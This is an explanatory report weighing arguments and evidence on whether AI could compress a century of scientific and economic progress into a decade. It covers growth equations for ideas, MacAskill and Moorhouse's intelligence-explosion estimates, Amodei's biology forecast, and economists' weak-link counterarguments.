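# Will AI make science and technology advance much faster? The arguments, the evidence and the forecasts

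## What it would mean for progress to speed up

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, and the people who study it disagree about how it will affect the pace of science and technology. Some expect a century of ordinary progress in a decade. Others expect AI to leave long-run growth about where it was, as electricity and the computer did. Much of the disagreement is over evidence, but some arises because "progress" can refer to the abilities of AI models, the output of laboratories or the size of the economy, which can grow at different speeds.

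The argument for a speed-up predates any machine that could cause one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", followed by the work of the British mathematician I. J. Good. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than any science had made before.

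Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, boiled this down to a few lines, which anyone can read in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century; the 1962 essay had guessed 1978. The dates were wrong, which by itself does no damage to the reasoning. A better objection stands at the end of the 1962 essay, where an editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. (The editor's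 example was psychical research.)

### Three separate claims

One claim is that AI itself will improve faster, for instance because AI systems take over the work of designing AI systems. A second is that science and technology as a whole will advance faster, and a third is that the economy will grow faster. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Even if a model became twice as good at biology every few months, a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI could also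 improve faster merely because companies spend more on chips and staff, which would be no reason to expect faster progress in fields where nobody is spending more. Whether that speed-up could continue without the extra spending depends on how much each gain in AI capability helps produce the next.

Faster scientific progress may not speed up economic growth either. A proof of a famous conjecture adds next to nothing to national income in the year it appears. Useful inventions do add to it, but slowly. Electricity and computers took about fifty years to change the economy, as Jones notes in the slides for a talk with the same title. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about the journal version of the paper, the blogger accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but still expects only a modest addition to growth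 in the medium term.

The reverse inferences also fail. An economy can grow faster without help from science if AI takes over paperwork that firms used to pay people to do. Laboratories can discover more by learning to use AI models, even if the models have stopped improving. Some definitions of "transformative" AI treat economic and scientific effects separately. The definitions in CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, include an economic test, under which AI might account for more than half of the world's wages, and a scientific test, under which AI systems make major discoveries on their own.

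### How people measure progress

Scientific progress has no natural unit, so economists mostly measure its effects. The broadest measure is output or income per person, which has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts the rate at 1.75% for 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% for 1950 to 1994. But income per person also rises for reasons that have little to do with invention. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, roughly divides the 2% annual growth since 1950 into 0.5 percentage points from longer schooling, 0.2 points from a larger share of the population having jobs, and the remaining 1.3 points from total factor productivity.

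Total factor productivity, the usual economic proxy for technology, is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting what the extra workers and machines account for. They credit the rest to better ways of doing things, but it also includes anything else they haven't measured. Jones attributes about 0.3 of the 1.3 points to a better use of people's talents as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, though he says this number is very uncertain. In countries such as Italy and Spain, total factor productivity has fallen for as long as two decades, although nobody thinks these countries lost knowledge in that time.

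These measures are noisier over short periods. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts growth in US output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the pace of 1995 to 2004. It regards the large rise and fall during the Covid pandemic as probably mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was still working and how intensively firms operated. Writing for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson adds that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting the economy-wide numbers. Income and productivity also leave out most of what has no price. For example, a vaccine sold for a few dollars adds only a few dollars to national income, however much it benefits the child who receives it.

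Counting patents or papers avoids some of these problems, but it gives a trivial patent the same weight as a major one. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) compares the number of private-sector researchers in the United States with the number of patents they applied for and received. The number of researchers had grown by nearly 5% a year since the early 1950s, but patents did not keep pace. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, meanwhile, grew by about 1.2% a year. Researchers may have become less productive, or firms may have patented a smaller share of what they found, and we can't tell which from patent counts alone.

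### Level effects and growth effects

At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years and multiplies by about 7.2 in a century (1.02 to the power 100). To fit that century's growth into a decade, income would have to grow by about 22% a year (the tenth root of 7.2 is about 1.22), doubling every three and a half years. In this report, a "steep acceleration" means a lasting rise of roughly tenfold or more in the rate of progress, and this jump from 2% to 22% is an example measured in income.

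Suppose instead that AI makes everyone 20% more productive over ten years and then stops raising productivity. Growth runs at nearly 4% a year for the decade, then returns to 2%. People stay a fifth richer than they would otherwise have been, but their incomes grow no faster than before. Economists call this one-time gain in what an economy can produce a level effect, to distinguish it from a growth effect, which is a lasting change in how fast production grows. Five years in, no one could tell from the growth figures alone which of the two was under way.

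Level effects can also raise growth for a very long time. Americans had about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and that increase alone added about half a percentage point a year to growth. The gain then ran out, as graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s and people can spend only so much of their lives in school. By Jones's accounting, self-limiting gains like this one produced more than 80% of the growth in US income per person since 1950. Ten or twenty years of fast growth would therefore be welcome, but would not settle whether the growth rate had changed permanently.

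### Why steady progress has needed ever more researchers

In many growth models of the early 1990s, an economy with more researchers grew faster, permanently. Double the researchers and the growth rate doubled. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. At its heart is an equation for the growth of ideas. In the notation of the 2021 paper:

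growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, or roughly the level of technology, and R is the number of researchers. If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is lower, progress increases by less because some researchers duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is above zero, each further one per cent of improvement takes more work than the last.

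A fixed staff of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement every year, because the easier ideas are already in use. To keep the percentage steady, the staff has to grow. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy, taking λ as 1, which means research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing at 1%. If the staff stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. On this view, electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from falling below 2%, and Jones allows that AI could be the latest such idea, maintaining the old rate for a while longer.

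In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern inside particular industries. They defined research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Chip density grew at a stable rate of about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of their data each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its initial level. They also found that research productivity fell for crop yields, in medical research on cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual firms, though at very different speeds, with estimates of β ranging from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

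Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, argues that it is odd to treat constant percentage growth as the normal case. Chips had become some 32 million times denser. Going from 32 million to 64 million is a vastly larger step than going from one to two, so it seems reasonable that it should take twenty-odd times the staff. This is right for chips because, with β as low as 0.2, each researcher adds more transistors than a predecessor did, even though the percentage gain per researcher is smaller. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole because, with β near 3, even steps of equal absolute size take more effort than they used to.

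The effect of a one-time increase in research effort also depends on β. Suppose AI doubled effective research effort tomorrow and then added nothing more. With β at 3 and λ at 1, the growth rate of technology would jump from 1% to 2% and then start to fall. Jones calculates that it would be halfway back to 1% in 14 years, and that technology would settle about 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed, which is a level effect. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, the growth rate would take about two hundred years to fall halfway back, and technology would end up 32 times as high as it otherwise would have been. Within the lifetimes of people now alive, that would be hard to distinguish from a growth effect.

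With β at 3 and λ at 1, a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to be ten times its present size on the first day and about 200 times by the end, because researchers would face a century's worth of increasingly hard problems within ten years. If duplication is serious, with λ at one half, the first-day increase would have to be a hundredfold. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast, but the number of copies of a computer program might, which is why the equation matters so much to the argument about AI. The argument is most vulnerable where the equation treats research effort as a single number, R. If people still have to do some research tasks, 200 times as much of everything else may not amount to 200 times the effort.

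### Today's AI and two ways of scoring it

The leading AI models of 2026 are built with one family of methods, the current paradigm. Developers train a very large neural network, a program with many adjustable connections, on huge datasets. They improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. They also give it more computation to use when answering, and run it as an agent that carries out a long series of steps with software tools. Good's 1962 essay proposes a similar approach, in which partly random networks learn from demonstration and reinforcement.

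Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

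The research group Epoch AI finds that models reach the top of a typical benchmark, a standard set of test problems, within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The group therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It judges how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. To give a sense of the scale, two small OpenAI models from August 2025, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, score about 139 and about 142. GPT-5 nano solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics, and GPT-5 mini solved 19%.

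The time horizon has a more tangible unit: the time a task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI model attempt each task several times and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's uncertainty range for the 12-hour figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limit.

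A 12-hour horizon means that a model could do work that takes a human 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours, a misreading that one of the measure's creators corrected in a note for METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a wider set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes tasks that take people far longer and some that require judgement as well as working code.

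## The case for a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most detailed argument that AI could supply the huge rise in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade. They ask readers to imagine everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

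MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more likely than not that the next century's worth of progress will happen in ten years. That decade would start soon after AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers, a point they call parity. They think parity is likely within two decades and fairly likely within a few years.

### How fast AI research effort grows

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. To compare AI with that, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people working remotely who would contribute as much. They multiply two trends to estimate that this effort will be growing 25-fold a year when it matches human research effort, if present trends last that long.

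A model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper to run. Each year, developers put about 4.5 times as much computation into their largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these have the same effect as increasing training computation more than tenfold a year. A company can use this gain to make a more able model, or an equally able one that costs less to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume the second and take running costs to fall about tenfold a year. As a check, they cite the price of GPT-3.5, which was $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

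The computing capacity available for running models is also growing, about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the first trend's factor of ten, this means that each year the world could run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability.

The tenfold fall in running costs is the least certain of these numbers. One of the paper's footnotes implies that halving the cost of running a model takes four times the training, not twice, so a tenfold gain in training would cut running costs only about 3.2-fold. The prices don't show which figure is right, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. If running costs fell 3.2-fold, AI research effort would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still far more than the argument requires.

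MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is too low, because developers could also make the AI researchers smarter. They cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four very strong players. The game shows how much ability matters, but it also shows that adding more people can help very little, and the 25-fold estimate counts only the number of researchers.

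For the decade after parity, they work out a conservative and an aggressive case:

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computation for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

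The conservative case assumes that training runs have hit the limits of the power supply and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Its fivefold annual growth gives a total of about ten million-fold over ten years, but a later passage in the paper puts the total at ten billion-fold. The case is less cautious about algorithms than the paper's moderate forecast for the coming decade. It has algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year with no growth in training runs, while the moderate forecast has them improving only 2-fold a year with training runs still growing.

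### From research effort to years of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation as Jones, with λ (for duplicated work) at 0.75 and β (for ideas getting harder to find) at 2.4. If technology A and research effort R both start at 1, then:

growth rate of A = 1.25% × R^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Research effort that grows by 4% a year can sustain technology growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Over a century, that rate multiplies technology by about 3.5.

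To fit that century into a decade, progress has to run ten times as fast from the first day. With λ at 0.75, this takes 21.5 times the research effort, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, to keep up with the faster rise in difficulty. Ten years of that is another factor of 29, and 21.5 times 29 is about 620. If research effort rises smoothly, with no jump on the first day, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double roughly every year, for a total of about a thousandfold. (Solving the equation gives slightly more, about 2.2-fold a year.)

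In the conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold, but most of the increase is lost to diminishing returns. Duplicated work alone reduces it to ten million to the power 0.75, or about 180,000-fold, a loss of more than 98%. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances. Once technology reaches 50 times its starting level, the same number of researchers achieve a percentage gain only one twelve-thousandth as large as at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would end the decade at about that level, which would take a little over 300 years at the ordinary rate. Solving the equation continuously gives about 280 years.

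The result holds up well when the growth rates change. If algorithms improved twofold a year, as in the moderate forecast, the decade would produce about 230 years of progress. If algorithms stopped improving and only the computing capacity for running models kept doubling each year, it would still produce about 80. In a summary for Forethought, the organisation that published the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that business as usual would require present trends to more or less stop. That is right within their equation, so a sceptic has a stronger case against the equation, or against the assumption that AI reaches parity at all, than over whether the growth is fivefold or fourfold.

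### Talent and training

In an October 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith writes that until 2026 the main input to science was talented and highly trained human brains, and that two things kept these scarce.

The first is that the supply of talented researchers is limited. The most able people tend to go into research first, so a country that hires ten times as many researchers gets worse ones on average. Smith cites a 2024 estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this effect had lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37% to 53%. If so, part of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured came from researchers being less able on average, rather than from ideas getting harder to find. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so adding more of them would not lower the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same estimate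 to argue that λ for AI researchers may be closer to 1 than to 0.75.

The second is training. A human scientist needs decades of education and then more years to reach the edge of a field, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. An AI model can take in a whole literature quickly, and every copy of the model starts with that knowledge. It can also combine methods from more fields than one person has time to learn.

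Both points are sound, and they explain why adding AI researchers could work better than adding people has. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and a million of them may try the same few ideas. That would lower λ again, though nobody has measured by how much. Smith also accepts that people may still have to do some essential task, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, where AI has improved more slowly. He thinks this probably won't last much longer, but he doesn't rule it out.

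### A compressed century of biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the best-known version of the claim in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That period would begin once someone builds "powerful AI", which the essay sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

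Amodei bases his argument on how much additional intelligence would help with a given task and what else would slow it down, not on a growth equation. In biology, the obstacles include slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things and the rules for testing drugs on people. But he thinks a small number of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in the field. Most of these are tools for measuring or altering living systems, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. In his view, if AI multiplied the rate of such discoveries by ten, most progress in biology would speed up too.

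Amodei gives three reasons to think that intelligence is the limit on these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many were made long after they became possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. And many began as cheap side projects, so money was not the obstacle. The delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because Amodei also blames some of them on a scientific community that would not support promising work, a problem that more intelligence would not directly fix.

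In the essay, Amodei argues for a tenfold speed-up but is sceptical of a hundredfold one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take a minimum time and have to be repeated. He treats this as a fixed delay that still leaves room for a great deal of work in parallel. In medicine, a pipeline in which every drug takes seven years can still deliver ten times as many drugs if ten times as many enter it. Within a ten-year window, though, patients would get only the drugs that entered in the first three years.

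Amodei's forecast therefore depends on trials becoming much shorter. He argues that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about a year from start to finish could be normal for drugs that work as well. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

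In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei strongly believed the country of geniuses would exist within a year or two. At an Anthropic event on AI in science, held in San Francisco on 30 June, he did not expect the compression within the next two years and said it might come a decade from now, according to an Arabic version of a Fast Company report in Asharq Al-Awsat. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him at the same event on whether AI will become a general scientific collaborator: "I can't be confident, because we don't know the future, but I'm optimistic."

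This is less of a retreat than it may seem. On the 2024 essay's aggressive timeline, its list of medical advances would be complete in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036, and a decade from June 2026 is the late end of that range. Amodei's confidence has varied more than the dates. In July 2026, Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year, IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's public share sale, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in less than a decade", according to Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went back to saying that AI "could" compress a century into a decade, and admitted that results so far are preliminary,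 according to Expansión (2026), in *La IA “te necesita”*. Amodei made the boldest claim when Anthropic had most to gain from it, and the more careful versions are a better guide to what Amodei can defend.

The drug developers at the June event expected smaller gains. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led the research behind the weight-loss drug Wegovy, said that recruiting 20,000 people for a five-year study can take two years. AI could shorten the recruiting but not the study itself. Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, thought the time from choosing a candidate drug to finishing development could fall from 12 years to seven or eight. Narasimhan also sits on Anthropic's board (Anthropic, *The Briefing*, 2026), so he has no obvious reason to understate what AI can do.

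### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to lead to an industrial explosion. Machines have always needed people to run them, so adding machines without adding workers raised output by less and less. If AI can do the thinking and robots the manual work, this limit goes away. Robots could mine materials and build factories, power plants and more robots, and the system would grow by making more of itself.

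How fast a stock of automated factories grows depends on how long a factory takes to build another. High-tech factories and power plants now take one to three years to build, excluding permit delays, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years and that three quarters of them are used to build more. The stock would then grow 1.75-fold every two years and double in about two and a half. That is faster than the three-and-a-half-year doubling of income needed to fit a century of economic growth into a decade, though a stock of factories is not the same as income.

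They also use the profit on a robot to estimate how fast the number of robots could grow. Suppose a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year. It can work nearly around the clock, about five times the worker's hours, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. Running costs are perhaps $25,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in under six months. An owner who spent all the profit on more robots could double their number twice a year.

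The calculation is right for the first robots, but it uses today's wages. A billion robots would compete with each other, so the price of manual work would collapse and the return would fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the market would saturate at some point, but they also expect robots to get much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total ever made. At the same rate, a robot would cost about 97.5% less by the time factories were making a billion a year.

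MacAskill and Moorhouse use biology to estimate the fastest growth that might be physically possible. Fruit flies have brains, senses and limbs, and in good conditions their total mass can double in less than a week. This shows that very fast self-copying is possible, but not that anyone can build a mining and chip-making industry that does it. Humans would have to build the first robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start. Growth would still have a lot of room, because humanity uses energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

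### If AI replaces only part of the research workforce

All of these calculations treat AI effort as a full substitute for human effort. But research also needs lab work, equipment and time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of their equation in which thinking accounts for 70% of research input and physical work and equipment for the other 30%. The 70% is labour's share of American research spending. It may be too high, since some of that labour is bench work that a computer program can't do, although AI might also replace some non-labour spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if the physical input stays fixed, a century of progress in a decade would need about a 10,000-fold increase in thinking, rather than a thousandfold one.

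The same equation gives results for other weights. In the table, AI effort grows fivefold a year, as in the conservative case, and everything else stays at its present amount:

| Share of research input that AI can supply | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 280 |
| 70% | about 170 |
| 50% | about 100 |
| 30% | about 45 |
| 10% | about 15 |

So if AI could supply only half of what research needs, progress would still be at least ten times as fast as it is now. If AI could supply only 30%, progress would be more than four times as fast.

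These results depend on the equation multiplying its two inputs, which means that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. At the 70% weight, a ten million-fold rise in thinking counts as an 80,000-fold rise in research effort, with the same laboratories and technicians as today. That is believable for mathematics but very hard to believe for cancer research, even if AI designs each experiment perfectly, replaces some with simulations and gets more out of old data, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

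Suppose instead that research needs thinking and laboratory work in fixed proportions. If thinking became free and laboratories got all the money that now pays for it, research could expand at most about 3.3-fold unless total spending rose. Technology would at first grow at about 3% a year instead of 1.25%, then slow down as ideas got harder to find, and the decade would produce roughly 18 years of progress. Even a ten-million-fold increase in AI effort would not change that figure. The truth probably lies between the two formulas and differs from field to field. Economists who expect weak links to hold research back place it nearer the second.

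Waiting causes a similar problem, because some research tasks have to happen one after another and can't be split among many workers. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative equation in which each extra batch of researchers finds less work that can be done in parallel. Under that equation, a ten-million-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas never get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they concede, it is unclear whether progress would be ten times as fast. This is the most damaging concession in the paper, because it puts the conclusion in doubt even if AI effort grows as much as they expect.

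MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. This may well be true of knowledge, and partial substitution weakens it less than any other part of the argument, because these fields need little besides thinking. It is harder to apply to the economy. They note in another footnote that an industry that becomes far more productive can shrink as a share of the economy if people don't want much more of what it makes, and its progress then counts for less in the total.

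The industrial explosion depends most on full automation, because if factories still need people for one step, they can multiply only as fast as workers can be hired. Amodei's claim about biology is an intermediate case. In his essay, AI directs experiments as well as analysing data, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, so the claim doesn't require all manual work to be automated. The tenfold speed-up would still need more laboratories, and someone has to build and staff them before it can start.

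## The case that the slowest steps set the pace

Many economists expect a much smaller speed-up than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. Research and production both consist of many tasks that depend on one another, so if one necessary task stays slow, speeding up the others helps less and less. Economists call the slow task a weak link. Conversable Economist explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, had turned brittle in the cold. Better engines would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring theory" of economic development.

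Hardly anyone denies that weak links exist, but people disagree about how much one slow task holds back the rest. Economists can express the size of this effect as a single number.

### Averages that the smallest number dominates

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each moving at speed 1, and AI makes one of them a thousand times faster. The speed of the whole project is some kind of average of the two, and the kind makes an enormous difference:

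| Kind of average | θ | New speed of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (the everyday average) | 1 | 500.5 |
| Geometric | 0 | 31.6 |
| Harmonic | −1 | just under 2 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 |

All four come from one formula, which raises each speed to the power θ (theta), takes the ordinary average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. When θ is zero or minus infinity, the result is the value that the formula approaches. The lower θ is, the more the slowest task dominates.

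The harmonic average describes a project whose tasks happen one after another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each task. If two tasks each take half the total time, making one instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

### Speed limits on research

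In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of earlier sections) applies these averages to research on a fixed budget. About two thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for people, so he sets the share of machines, from computers to microscopes, at one third. In his main example, θ is −1.

If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took on no new ones, research would go little more than twice as fast. In a laboratory that divides its budget well, those tasks take a third of the time and a third of the money. If they took no time, the project would run 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the machine budget on more researchers, who would get through the remaining tasks 1.5 times as fast. Multiplied together, the two gains would make the project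 2.25 times as fast.

Even this limit may be too high, because that third of spending includes buildings, materials and particle accelerators, which intelligence cannot replace. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, each of the two gains shrinks to a factor of 1.2, and the combined limit falls to 1.44.

The limit rises steeply once AI also takes over tasks from researchers. Benjamin Jones's limits, in the middle column of the table, assume that a laboratory can hire as many extra researchers as it can afford at today's wages. That may be true of one laboratory, but not of all of them at once. The last column therefore assumes a fixed number of researchers, who can move to whatever tasks are left.

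| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible pace | With no extra researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 150 times |

The pace of research cannot rise tenfold, the threshold for a steep acceleration, until AI can do slightly more than half of what researchers now do, however good it is at those tasks. To reach that threshold, AI would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines if it could do 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it could do 80%. Even if machines did all research, the pace would again rise only 2.25-fold if they were no more cost-effective than they are now. On these numbers, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not deliver a tenfold speed-up if most research tasks still needed a person at a lab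 bench.

The same formula applies to the example at the end of the previous section, in which thinking supplies 70% of research and becomes practically free. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation is the case where θ = 0, and it gives about 170 years of progress in a decade. Fixed proportions, where θ is minus infinity, give about 18 years. With θ at −1, research effort rises 11-fold and the decade brings about 35 years of progress, which more than triples the pace but falls well short of a century in a decade.

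All these multiples apply only at first, before ideas get harder to find. Under Charles Jones's equation, with β at 3, a lasting 2.25-fold rise in research effort would eventually lift technology about 31% above its old path, after which it would grow at its old rate. Still, Benjamin Jones does not treat modest gains as disappointing. Productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would multiply living standards almost 50-fold over 150 years, instead of about 15-fold.

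### Why mathematics and medicine come out differently

Benjamin Jones takes his value of θ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how the results of teams in science and invention vary with their members. If one weak member lowers the whole team's result, θ is low. Jones and Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields and found that it was below zero in every one and about −1 in the typical field.

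He also suggests a rougher test, whether progress sped up dramatically when an important research task became vastly easier. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit but still left people plenty to do. These examples suggest that θ is low, although none of those machines could take over other research tasks related to its own, as an AI system might.

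Even with the same θ, fields differ in how much of their work AI can do. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so the limit is very high. Research on AI itself also needs computing power for experiments. In drug development and particle physics, a large share of the work is experimental. To develop a cancer drug, a team has to identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and finally people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made one early step far easier, but Benjamin Jones thinks that alone does not speed up the wider search for drugs very much.

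For some experiments, the limit is tighter than his formula implies. In the formula, a laboratory can speed up a slow task by spending more, but more money can't shorten a five-year drug trial. Permission can also be a weak link. For example, an economist who wants to use confidential US census data has to wait for the Census Bureau's approval.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast fields to make up for slow ones, but Benjamin Jones expects the slow fields to pull the average down. He argues that products and industries depend on one another as research tasks do, so weak links hold back progress there too. He finds the same pattern in health. A person spared cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so a large gain in healthy lifespan needs progress against many diseases at once.

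### AI as a search tool

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as another task that is hard to speed up. They describe science as a search through combinations of existing ideas. Thirty ideas can combine in more than a billion ways, too many for a person to examine, but AI can narrow the search to promising ones if it has enough data to learn from. People still have to decide which questions deserve an answer and which results are interesting rather than noise.

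One of their examples is an experiment by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan on how judges decide whom to release before trial. An algorithm had learned to predict the decision from a defendant's face, but no one could understand which features it was using. The researchers had it alter police photographs step by step to raise the predicted chance of release, then asked people to name what had changed. People said the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. Researchers would probably never have noticed the link between fuller faces and release unaided, but it took people to turn it into a hypothesis.

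Agrawal and his co-authors divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science. This formula implies larger gains from AI than Benjamin Jones's, because a tenfold gain in design raises the productivity of science tenfold even if testing does not improve. They are less optimistic in their verbal argument, where they expect experiments and clinical trials to hold back overall progress, possibly for a long time.

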